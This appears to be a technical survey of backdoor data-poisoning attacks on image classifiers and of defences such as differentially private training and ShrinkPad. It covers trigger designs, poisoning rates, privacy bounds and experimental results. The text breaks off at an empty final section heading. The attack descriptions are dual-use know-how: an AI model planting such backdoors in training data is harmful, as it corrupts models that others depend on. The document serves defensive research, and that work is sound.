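# Clean accuracy and backdoor removal in defences that use differentially private training or input shrinking

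## Backdoor poisoning, the defences compared, and how they are scored

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters some of the training images so that the trained model outputs a chosen label (the target label) whenever an image contains a particular pattern or distortion (the trigger). Anyone who trains on images from untrusted sources runs this risk. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

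Two of the simplest defences against backdoor poisoning are DP-SGD and ShrinkPad. DP-SGD, a training method from data privacy research, limits each training image's influence on the model and adds noise to obscure it. ShrinkPad shrinks an image slightly and pads it back to size before the model classifies it. Both often lower accuracy on ordinary images, and both can leave the backdoor working. Another defence, which takes more work, is to find the training images that are probably poisoned and retrain without trusting them. How these methods compare depends heavily on what the attacker can control and what the reported percentages measure.

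### Planting a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker stamps the same 2-by-2-pixel square into the corner of 2,500 training images and changes their labels to class 3, "cat". The share of the training set that the attacker alters, here 5%, is called the poisoning rate.

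The victim then trains on the mixture in the usual way. Only the square connects a picture of a truck to the label "cat", and the same square appears on thousands of other pictures with that label, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to treat the square as a sign of a cat. Gradient descent strengthens this association because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, examples that the model currently gets wrong produce larger updates, and mislabelled pictures start out wrong. With no defence, Huang and colleagues' network (a ResNet-18, a common convolutional design) classified 94.92% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the target label to 100% of the triggered images from other classes.

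A rate of 5% gives the attacker far more poisoned data than some attacks have needed. Turner and colleagues reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15% of the training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added around 50 pictures to a face recognition set of about 600,000 and reached a success rate above 90%.

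In the threat model for these attacks, the attacker may change training images and labels but cannot change the network's architecture, loss function or training schedule. The defender runs the training but cannot vouch for the data, and may not have a separate set of images known to be clean. Du, Jia and Song (2019) had this situation in mind when they wrote about crowdsourced data in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*. Some of the original attack papers assume a stronger attacker, who also trains the model and hands it over finished.

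### Four standard attacks

The attack in the example is BadNets (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which uses a small fixed patch and a false label. In the paper's single-target tests on handwritten digits, the attack raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

In Chen and colleagues' Blended attack, the attacker faintly mixes a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into the training image and again changes the label. Each pixel becomes α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original, so the trigger is spread over the entire image. Huang and colleagues' tests use α = 0.1.

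In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the attacker bends some images slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern, and changes their labels. Other images get random warps but keep their true labels, which forces the model to learn the attacker's exact warp rather than warping in general.

Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack leaves every label correct. The attacker takes images that already belong to the target class, perturbs them until a classifier struggles to recognise them, and then adds the patch. Because the object is hard to recognise, the model learns to rely on the patch.

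The differences between these attacks matter for the defences. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that moving a BadNets patch by two or three pixels at test time cut its success from 100% to below 50%. An overlay or a warp doesn't share this weakness, because it has no single position to disturb. False labels can also help to reveal poisoned images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned and falsely labelled. About 20 of those 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss. Correctly labelled poison is much harder to detect this way.

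Poisoning rates can mislead a reader who compares papers. Turner and colleagues state theirs as shares of one class, so their 6% is 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the same attack, Huang and colleagues poison 25% of the target class, which is 2.5% of the training set.

The WaNet trigger also differs between datasets. Huang and colleagues reimplemented WaNet as a pure poisoning attack and tested it on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs (224 by 224 pixels). With the original coarse control grid of 4 by 4 points, the attack succeeded on only 6.87% of triggered images. They reached 96.22% by refining the grid to 224 by 224 points, one per pixel, and leaving out the randomly warped images. Neighbouring pixels then shift independently, so the ImageNet version is closer to a fine jitter than to Nguyen and Tran's smooth bend.

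### DP-SGD and differential privacy

Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent computes, for a small batch of images, the average direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the loss falls. DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it, alters that average. One update runs like this:

1. For each image i in a random batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ.
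2. If gᵢ is longer than the clipping bound C, scale it down to length C. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size L and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters and η for the step size:

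g̃ = (1/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

θ ← θ − η g̃

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. The direction never changes, so a mislabelled truck can still push the model to associate the square with "cat", but no harder per step than any other image whose gradient is at the limit.

The noise can be much larger than the summed gradients. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million parameters, and each receives its own random draw. At σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 0.5 × √11,000,000, or 1,700, while the clipped gradients of 128 images add up to a length of at most 128. Training still makes progress because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way, but the noise might still reduce accuracy.

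What the procedure buys in return is differential privacy. Call two training sets adjacent if one contains a single image-label pair that the other lacks. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent sets d and d′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1 the probability can grow by about 10%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one over the number of training examples, or below 0.00002 for CIFAR-10.

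Every update uses some of the privacy budget, so the trainer has to track the total. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34. The clipping bound C does not enter this calculation because, as *Lap2* (2026) explains, DP-SGD scales the noise by C only after the accounting. Two runs with the same ε can therefore clip very differently and produce very different models. The learning rate, batch size and activation function also strongly affect the results, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), so a single untuned run is weak evidence about the method.

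Du and colleagues proposed using this privacy tool to defend against backdoors. They regard poisoned images as outliers, and reason that a model that hardly depends on any single example should not learn from a few unusual ones. However, the inequality above applies to one example, while the attacker in the CIFAR-10 case controls 2,500.

### ShrinkPad, and detection and retraining

ShrinkPad, introduced by Li and colleagues (2020), exploits the sensitivity of triggers to position. It shrinks the test image by a few pixels, places it at a random position on a black background of the original size, and passes the result to the classifier. In both the 2020 paper and the shorter workshop version by Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, the method transforms only test images. The backdoor stays in the model, but moving the trigger is meant to stop it from activating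 the backdoor. Some studies also shrink images during training. This is a different defence because the network learns from shrunken images, so results for one version do not carry over to the other.

In detection and retraining methods, the defender scores every training image for signs of poisoning, such as an unusual loss or an unusual position among the network's internal features, sets the suspicious images aside, and trains again. The second training run may drop those images or keep them without their labels. Huang and colleagues' own defence keeps the labels of the half of the training set with the lowest loss and uses the other half as unlabelled images, so a clean image flagged by mistake loses its label but stays in the training set.

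### What each defence requires

| Defence | Control of training | Trusted clean images | Access to test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Yes | No | No |
| ShrinkPad | No | No | Yes |
| Detection and retraining | Yes | Some methods | No |

ShrinkPad requires the least. Someone who rents a model through another company's interface and can't retrain or inspect it can still shrink images before sending them. Detection methods differ in whether they need clean data. In the catalogue of 32 defences in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the detectors SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE need a clean subset alongside the suspect data, whereas Huang and colleagues' defence works from the poisoned set alone. Comparisons often include neural cleanse and neural attention distillation, which repair a model after training and need clean images. Huang and colleagues gave each of them 5% of the clean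 training set, an advantage that DP-SGD and ShrinkPad did not have.

The table leaves out two drawbacks of DP-SGD: its training time and the need to choose σ. Du and colleagues report that an epoch, one pass through the data, could take up to 80 times longer than in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues tried nine values of σ between 0 and 1 and reported the one with the widest gap between clean accuracy and attack success. A real defender could not choose σ this way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

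### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues call it benign accuracy.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. It is Pr[f(G(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where f is the classifier, G adds the trigger to an image x, y is the true label and t is the target label. The condition y ≠ t excludes images from the target class, because labelling them t is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. On CIFAR-10, this leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test images.

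Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered test images that receive their true label, Pr[f(G(x)) = y]. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the term "poisoned accuracy" for the same quantity on text, which is easy to misread as a measure of the attacker's success. Wu and colleagues call it "robust accuracy" in BackdoorBench.

Since each image gets only one label, attack success and recovered accuracy over the same 9,000 images add up to at most 100%, but they can add up to much less. Suppose that after some defence the model labels 900 of the triggered images "cat", gives 4,500 their true labels and gives 3,600 some other wrong label. The attack success rate is then only 10%, but half of the triggered images are still misclassified. Even a useless model that labels every image "ship" has an attack success rate of zero.

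A model can misclassify a triggered image as something other than the attacker's target for at least two reasons. The defence may have damaged the model, so that it errs on triggered and ordinary images alike, or the trigger may hide or distort part of the picture. Gu and colleagues measured the second effect on a traffic-sign detector with no backdoor. Its average accuracy was 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on the same kind of signs with a yellow square stuck on them. The fair upper limit for recovered accuracy is therefore a clean model's accuracy on triggered images, which can be well below its accuracy on clean images.

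A damaged model also produces some attack successes by accident. If a ten-class classifier is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, it will give about 5.6% of triggered images the target label even with no backdoor present. So a small remaining attack success rate is hard to interpret when clean accuracy has collapsed. Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images that get the right label, would help, but Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success rate in their main results.

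## Theory: what differential privacy can guarantee against poisoned images

Differential privacy's guarantee extends from one training example to a group, but it weakens exponentially as the group grows. With the 2,500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example, it doesn't rule out a backdoor that works every time.

### Group privacy

Suppose the attacker changes k examples and so turns a clean training set D into a poisoned set D̃. These changes can happen one at a time, which gives a chain of k + 1 training sets in which each differs from the one before it by a single example. If the training algorithm M is (ε, 0)-differentially private, each link in the chain multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Over the whole chain,

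Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S].

This property is called group privacy. When δ is above zero, the small chances of failure also add up. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) gives a version of the inequality with a further term on the right-hand side, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this term exceeds 1 once k reaches 13, and the inequality then guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

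Under the definition of adjacent sets given earlier, one set has an example that the other lacks. Altering an image therefore takes two steps, a removal and an addition, and the exponent becomes 2kε. The next two results count a replacement or an added outlier as one step, which favours the defence.

### The bound of Ma, Zhu and Hsu

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a limit on what poisoning can achieve. They give every possible trained model a cost, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, a natural cost is the share of triggered test images that do not receive the target label, or one minus the attack success rate. Let J(D) be the average cost over the random noise in training. For any cost that is never negative,

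J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds a ≥ 0, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Replacing one example can shrink each of those probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can shrink the integral by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument k times gives the bound.

Suppose that a model trained on clean data gives the target label to 1% of triggered images, so that J(D) = 0.99. With ε = 1 and k = 5, the factor e^(−5) is 0.0067. Poisoning therefore can't push J below 0.0067, but that still allows an attack success rate of up to 99.3%. With k = 2,500, the factor is about 10^(−1086), and the bound allows a success rate of almost exactly 100%.

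The same theorem has a form for negative costs that is more useful when the attacker has few images. It caps the attack success rate after poisoning at e^(kε) times the rate before. With ε = 0.1 and five poisoned images (k = 5), a starting rate of 1% can rise to at most 1.65%. At ε = 1, the cap for five images is 148%, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the success rate at 50% or less from the same 1% start, a defender needs ε below 0.78 against 5 poisoned images, below 0.052 against 75, and below 0.0016 against 2,500.

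These figures assume δ = 0, which DP-SGD cannot provide. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for positive δ is weaker, and an attacker might be able to reduce the cost to zero. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula no longer rules out a perfect attack once 13 images are poisoned.

Differential privacy limits the effect of poisoning, so Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, ran poisoning attacks to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. If k poisoned examples raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 90%, then group privacy with δ = 0 requires ε to be at least ln(90)/k. For five examples this minimum is 0.9, so a successful attack is strong evidence against a claim of ε = 0.1. For 2,500 examples it is only 0.0018, so a backdoor that works well is compatible with a strict privacy budget if the attacker has poisoned enough images.

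At the poisoning rates common in image experiments, the bound does not establish whether DP-SGD works or fails. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks on simpler private learners did less damage than the bound allows. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) suggest in *DP-InstaHide* that this is probably because differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee and the worst case is rare in practice. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) also call the bound loose in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*

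### Du, Jia and Song's theorem

Du and colleagues studied how poorly a differentially private model fits the poisoned examples. If the model has a high loss on them, it hasn't learned to connect the trigger with the target label, and the defender can also use the loss to pick those examples out.

Let h* be the best possible model for the clean data. Du and colleagues call an example an outlier if its loss under h* exceeds the average clean loss by at least τ. They scale losses between 0 and 1, so τ is at most 1. A truck labelled "cat" easily qualifies, but a label-consistent poisoned image has the right label, so it qualifies only if the attacker's perturbation makes it hard for even h* to classify.

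Their Theorem 2 covers (ε, δ)-private training on n clean examples plus k outliers. With probability at least 1 − β,

(loss on an outlier) − (average loss on clean data) ≥ τ − 2 · [ ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) · √(n/2 · ln(2/β)) + e^(kε) − 1 + k · e^(kε) · δ ].

The losses are averages over the randomness of training. The term ξ measures how far a model trained privately on clean data is from h*, and it grows as ε shrinks because stricter privacy requires more noise. The other terms in the bracket grow with ε, and two of them also grow with the number of outliers. Du and colleagues conclude that ε should be neither too large nor too small.

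The theorem is useful only in a narrow range. For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and β = 0.05, the square root is about 333. At ε = 1, the second term alone is 572, and the theorem guarantees only that the difference in loss is at least about −1,140. This adds no information, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and the difference can never be below −1.

The theorem guarantees that outliers have a higher loss than clean data only if the bracketed term is below 0.5, even in the best case of τ = 1. With no outliers, δ = 0 and a perfectly trained model, this requires ε below 0.0015. With 3,000 outliers, about 5% of the data, ε must be below roughly 0.00013.

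Such budgets need a lot of noise. By the standard formula that Du and colleagues quote, a single noisy release at ε = 0.0015 and δ = 0.00001 needs noise with a standard deviation about 3,200 times the clipping bound. Random batches reduce this requirement, and repeated steps increase it. In Du and colleagues' tests on outlier detection, σ = 50 was already too much noise for the model to converge well, so ξ would probably be large long before the other terms became small.

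The theorem also assumes that a privately trained model's loss approaches that of h* on every example, which nobody has proved for neural networks. Du and colleagues checked this only by averaging over repeated runs. In their MNIST experiments, noise helped to expose backdoors, but the noise levels were far too low for the theorem to apply.

### Why a trigger can outlast ordinary features

A rough calculation of signal and noise gives a better idea of what happens during training. A batch of 128 images from a training set with a 5% poisoning rate contains 6.4 poisoned images on average. If their gradients all point in the same direction and each has length C after clipping, together they add 6.4C to the batch's gradient sum in that direction.

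DP-SGD adds noise that is equally strong in every direction, so the noise component along the trigger's direction has standard deviation σC, however many parameters the network has. The whole noise vector has length about σC√d, where d is the number of parameters.

For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and σ = 0.5, the typical noise along the trigger's direction is 0.5C, and the trigger signal is about 13 times as strong. The whole noise vector is about 260 times as long as the signal, but nearly all of that length lies in other directions.

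Over T steps, the signal grows to 6.4C · T, while the noise grows only to about σC√T because it is as likely to push one way as the other. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about 6.4√T/σ. At σ = 1, it reaches about 127 after one epoch on CIFAR-10, which is about 391 steps.

The same formula works for any feature with 128 · p · a in place of 6.4. Here p is the share of training images that contain the feature, and a is the component of each clipped gradient along the feature's direction, as a fraction of C. The values of a below are illustrative.

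| Feature | Share of images (p) | Aligned part (a) | Signal per step | Signal-to-noise ratio after 50 epochs at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on 2,500 images | 5% | 1 | 6.4C | 895 |
| Trigger on 75 images | 0.15% | 1 | 0.19C | 27 |
| Ordinary detail on 75 images | 0.15% | 0.1 | 0.019C | 2.7 |
| Peculiarity of one image | 0.002% | 1 | 0.0026C | 0.36 |

DP-SGD works as intended in the last row, where the noise hides a single image. It is much less effective against a pattern that repeats exactly on thousands of images.

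Clipping and noise make ordinary features harder to learn because these features vary between images. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show cats, so a batch contains 12.8 cats on average, twice the number of poisoned images. The cats' gradients would outweigh the trigger's if they all pointed the same way, but they agree only in part because cats differ in pose, colour and background. Clipping also limits the total length that each image can contribute across all its features. The features that most cats share may still be learned, but the signal from finer details that separate a few unusual cats from dogs can be weaker than the noise. Clean accuracy then falls while the backdoor keeps working.

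Several of these assumptions make the backdoor seem harder to remove than it would be in practice. The gradients of a truck and a ship with the same patch don't align perfectly, because one also pushes the model away from "truck" and the other away from "ship". Once the model has learned the trigger, its loss on the poisoned images drops, their gradients become shorter than C and the signal weakens. The trigger's direction also shifts as the network changes. Most importantly, the calculation treats directions as independent. In a real network, noise in the other 11 million directions disturbs the layers that detect the trigger, and enough of it will destroy the backdoor along with everything else. The calculation therefore explains why clean accuracy can go first, but doesn't show that it always will.

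Two recent theoretical papers support the claim about ordinary features. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small two-class convolutional network, where each image consists of one patch with a feature and one patch of random noise. Their upper bound on the test loss for a group of images includes a privacy term proportional to 1/(Λ · p · F), where p is the group's share of the training data, F is the strength of its feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise, and Λ falls as clipping shortens the group's gradients. The privacy term for a detail found in 0.1% of images is 50 times that for an equally strong pattern found in 5%. Stronger features also produce longer gradients, so clipping caps the benefit of a feature's strength but not of its frequency.

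Xu and Chen also show that accuracy can fall abruptly even though the loss rises smoothly. A prediction changes only when the noise outweighs the feature, so accuracy may hold steady as noise increases and then drop over a narrow range of noise levels.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, study a similar network trained with added noise but without clipping. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the feature that determines the label with the strength of the image's irrelevant background, which is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds. Ordinary training learns the feature if SNR^q · n is large enough, where n is the number of training examples and q is a constant above 2. Private training also requires SNR · n · ε to be large enough. When this second condition is the harder one to meet, halving ε doubles the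 SNR needed to learn the feature.

Neither paper studies backdoors. Both measure a feature's strength by the size of its pixel pattern. A four-pixel patch is weak by that measure, but it has the advantage of looking the same every time it appears.

### Certified robustness

The same training noise can give a stronger guarantee than Ma and colleagues' bound. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies individual predictions. The defender trains many models with DP-SGD, each with fresh noise, and also adds Gaussian noise to the test image before each model classifies it. The final answer is the label with the most votes. If the vote is lopsided enough, the certificate proves that the answer would stay the same even if an attacker added or removed up to R training examples and changed the test image by a distance of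 at most ρ, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

The improvement comes from tracking the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of a single pair (ε, δ). The method also combines training noise and test noise in one calculation. The paper corrects a 2023 certificate by Liu and colleagues, which wrongly assumed that r poisoned examples together can shift the summed gradient no further than one example can.

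The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, σ = 3, C = 1 and batches of 128. The paper plots certified accuracy (the share of test images whose prediction is both correct and certified) as curves, and its text gives no percentage for clean accuracy. However, the settings allow a rough estimate of how many poisoned examples the certificate can cover.

According to the paper, a DP-SGD step at these settings behaves much like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ divided by the share of the data in each batch. For CIFAR-10 this is 3/0.00256, or about 1,170 in units of C, while the attacker can shift the step by at most R in the same units. Eight epochs take 3,125 steps, which multiplies the attacker's influence relative to the noise by √3,125, or about 56, for a total shift of R · 56/1,170, or about R/21 standard deviations. If 99% of the models vote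 for the same label, an attacker needs a shift of 2.33 standard deviations to bring that label's share down to half. The certificate then covers about 48 additions and removals, equivalent to 24 altered images or 0.05% of the training set. With 99.9% agreement it covers about 32 altered images. Altering 2,500 images would allow a shift of nearly 240 standard deviations.

This is still a large improvement on the simpler bound. By the same approximation, the run has a privacy budget of about ε = 0.15 at δ = 0.00001. For an attacker who can make 48 changes, Ma and colleagues' formula would allow an attack success rate above 99.9%. The full curve limits it to just under 50% if the target label starts at 1%.

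The limit on the test image is just as tight. In one set of MNIST experiments, ρ is 0.2, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by a fifth of its range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A white 2-by-2 square on the black background of a digit has a distance of 2. Certifying against it with 99% agreement would require test noise with a standard deviation of about 0.86 per pixel, nearly the full range from black to white, even if the attacker had poisoned nothing. A faint overlay also exceeds the limit. Blending in a second picture at α = 0.1 changes each pixel only a little, but if the two pictures typically differ by 0.3, the distance over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.7.

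The paper compares DP-SGD with deep partition aggregation, a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. If there are 100 parts and each change affects only one, overturning a unanimous vote takes at least 50 changes, so this method also protects against dozens of changes rather than thousands.

### Protection from settings other than the noise

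Borgnia and colleagues' DP-InstaHide adds noise to the images instead of the gradients. It averages w training images and their labels, a technique called mixup, and adds random noise of scale b to the result. For suitably scaled data, producing N such mixtures satisfies differential privacy with ε ≤ N/(w · b), so averaging four images makes the guarantee at least four times as strong as using one. The method then relies on Ma and colleagues' bound for protection against poisoning, so the guarantee decays in the same way when the attacker poisons more images.

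The patch-attack tests suggest that privacy isn't the main reason for the protection. These tests mixed images without adding noise, so none of the models had a privacy guarantee. When the attacker put patches on 10% of the target class, attack success was 45.6% with ordinary training, 23.9% with mixup, and 7.0% with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Clean accuracy rose slightly with CutMix, from 94.3% to 95.1%. When the attacker patched the whole class, CutMix cut attack success from 98.3% to 14.1%, but with mixup it was 99.8%. CutMix worked far better even though the privacy theorem covers only mixup, probably because CutMix often produces pictures of the target class without the patch.

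Oprea and Jagielski make a similar objection to DP-SGD, arguing that any protection may come from clipping, which limits unusual gradients whether or not the trainer adds noise. They also point out that Ma and colleagues' theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. It doesn't compare either with a non-private model, so it doesn't show whether switching to private training would help.

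To test the effect of privacy itself, they used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the digits 3 and 5. They attacked one test image at a time by adding five copies of it with the wrong label. Their private version adds noise to the training objective and doesn't clip gradients. On their vulnerability scale, 0 means that the defence fully undoes the attack and 1 means that it does no better than ordinary training. The median score was 9.2 at ε = 2, 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stricter privacy made the model more vulnerable. Accuracy also dropped from 97.2% to 91.4% as ε fell from 2 to 0.5.

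Clipping without noise did better, with a median score of 0.24 at C = 0.2. The clipped model was less vulnerable than the ordinary one in 60% of cases, and its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.7% without clipping. Tighter clipping, at C = 0.05, was less safe, with a median score of 5.7, and it lowered accuracy to 88.0%.

These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors in image networks, because the models are linear, the attack targets a single image and there is no trigger. The vulnerability score also compares the defended model's loss with that of an ordinary model, so it counts damage from the privacy noise as success for the attacker. Oprea and Jagielski do this on purpose, since the image is misclassified whatever the cause, but it means that one can't tell from the scores whether noise weakens the attack itself. They acknowledge that Du and colleagues saw a benefit from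 private training in much larger models, and leave the disagreement unresolved.

Razmi and colleagues later held the clipping bound fixed on CIFAR-10 and varied only the noise. More noise reduced both attack success and clean accuracy, and the trade-off depended on the optimiser.

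## Controlled experiments on DP-SGD trained from scratch

The most favourable result for DP-SGD comes from Du and colleagues' test on MNIST. They reversed four pixels in the bottom right corner of some training digits and raised the labels of those digits by one, so a marked 3 became a "4" and a marked 9 became a "0". They trained a small convolutional network for 60 epochs. With 1% of the images poisoned, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 98.95% and an attack success rate of 97.12%. Clipping at C = 1, without noise, reduced attack success to 0.35% and clean accuracy to 97.84%.

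Poisoning more images didn't change the outcome. At 5% poisoning, or 3,000 images, clipping alone reduced attack success from 98.1% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 99.11% to 97.46%. Adding noise up to σ = 0.1 barely changed either figure. In further runs with σ = 0.5 and clipping bounds from 0.5 to 3, clean accuracy stayed between 96.29% and 97.48% and attack success stayed below 0.5%.

These models seem to have had no backdoor at all. A classifier with 97.84% accuracy misclassifies 2.16% of images. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it labels about 0.24% of images as the next digit up by chance, which is close to the 0.35% that Du and colleagues measured.

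Their loss measurements also show that the network did not learn the poisoned images when trained with clipping. They ranked the training images from highest to lowest loss and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. The score is 100 if every poisoned image comes before every clean one, and about 5 for a random ranking when 5% of the images are poisoned. At this poisoning rate, ordinary training scored 14.85 because the network had learned to fit most of the poisoned images. Training with clipping scored 95.33.

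Du and colleagues credit differential privacy with this robustness. However, clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, so their result fits better with Oprea and Jagielski's view that differential privacy itself is not the defence. Jagielski and colleagues explain why clipping hinders an attacker. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is the derivative of the loss multiplied by the example. Standard attacks make this derivative large, and doubling it halves the number of poisoned examples needed. Once the gradient reaches length C, a larger derivative has no further effect, so the attacker has to add more examples.

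### How poisoned gradients differ

This explanation assumes that poisoned images produce unusually long gradients. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. In each epoch, they compared the average gradient of the poisoned images with that of the clean images, by length and by direction. They compared direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

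In one set of tests, Hong and colleagues made poisoned images by laying a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and keeping the label "dress". With the coat at full strength, the training data contained coats labelled "dress" alongside ordinary coats labelled "coat". The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones throughout training and pointed against them, with cosine similarity closer to −1 for stronger overlays. The difference in length was larger in a network already trained on clean data, because its clean gradients had become short.

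A backdoor trigger produced a different pattern. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the top left corner of 1% of the training images, labelled them "coat", and added them to the training set of a network that had already learned the clean images. In the first epochs, the poisoned gradients were again much longer than the clean ones. The difference then shrank, and by the end of 20 epochs both the length ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero. The network had learned the square as a new feature that conflicted little with the old ones.

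In DP-SGD, clipping therefore acts on a trigger mainly while the network is still learning it, by limiting how fast the network can connect the square with "coat". Clipping doesn't reverse the connection afterwards, because the network then fits the poisoned images' labels and their gradients may be too small to clip. If training goes on for long enough, clipping might only delay the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues' averages probably overstate the length of individual poisoned gradients. Clean gradients point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged, whereas the gradients of images with the same square and the same label tend to reinforce each other. Part of the measured difference in length could therefore come from agreement in direction, which clipping does not change.

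### DP-SGD against poisoning without a trigger

Hong and colleagues used the white square only in this gradient analysis. The attacks they tested DP-SGD against had no trigger, although Razmi and colleagues later summarised the work as discouraging for backdoors. The tests still help explain when limiting gradients works.

Two of the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. They targeted a linear classifier that separated dresses from coats, trained on 10,800 clean images and up to 4,320 poisoned ones. With 4,320 poisoned images, random label flipping reduced accuracy by 2.8% of its original value. Clipping at C = 4 reduced this loss to 1.1%, but adding noise increased it again.

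Clipping failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which computes the most damaging examples. The attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8% and that of the model clipped at C = 2 by 21.7%. Hong and colleagues found that 3,970 of the 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of a single coat, and the other 350 were of two kinds of dress. They call such data unrealistic, but a backdoor attacker also repeats one pattern many times, and here too DP-SGD did not protect against the repetition.

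The other attacks tried to make the model misclassify one chosen test example. The attacker slightly alters a training example, keeping its correct label, until the network's internal features for it resemble those of the chosen example. When the victim retrains the model with the altered example included, the model may give the chosen example the same label.

Clipping often worked against a single poisoned example. On Fashion-MNIST, C = 1 reduced the attack's success rate to 1.33%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 categories, C = 0.1 reduced the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-10, where C = 0.1 reduced the success rate from 50% to 21% but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with σ = 0.4 reached about the same success rate with a 15%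 loss.

With several poisoned examples, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. On Purchase-100, the attack success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping bound, although the attacker needed an average of 5.43 examples at C = 0.1, compared with 1.08 at C = 8. Hong and colleagues explain that a batch can contain more than one poisoned example, so the clipped gradients of these examples add up. Adding noise of σ = 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

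Hong and colleagues also suggest why clean accuracy falls so much. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients of clean examples shrink as the model learns them. Late in training, the noise is therefore large compared with these gradients. They propose, but did not test, scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch, which would remove the privacy guarantee.

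### Noise sweeps on photographs and faces

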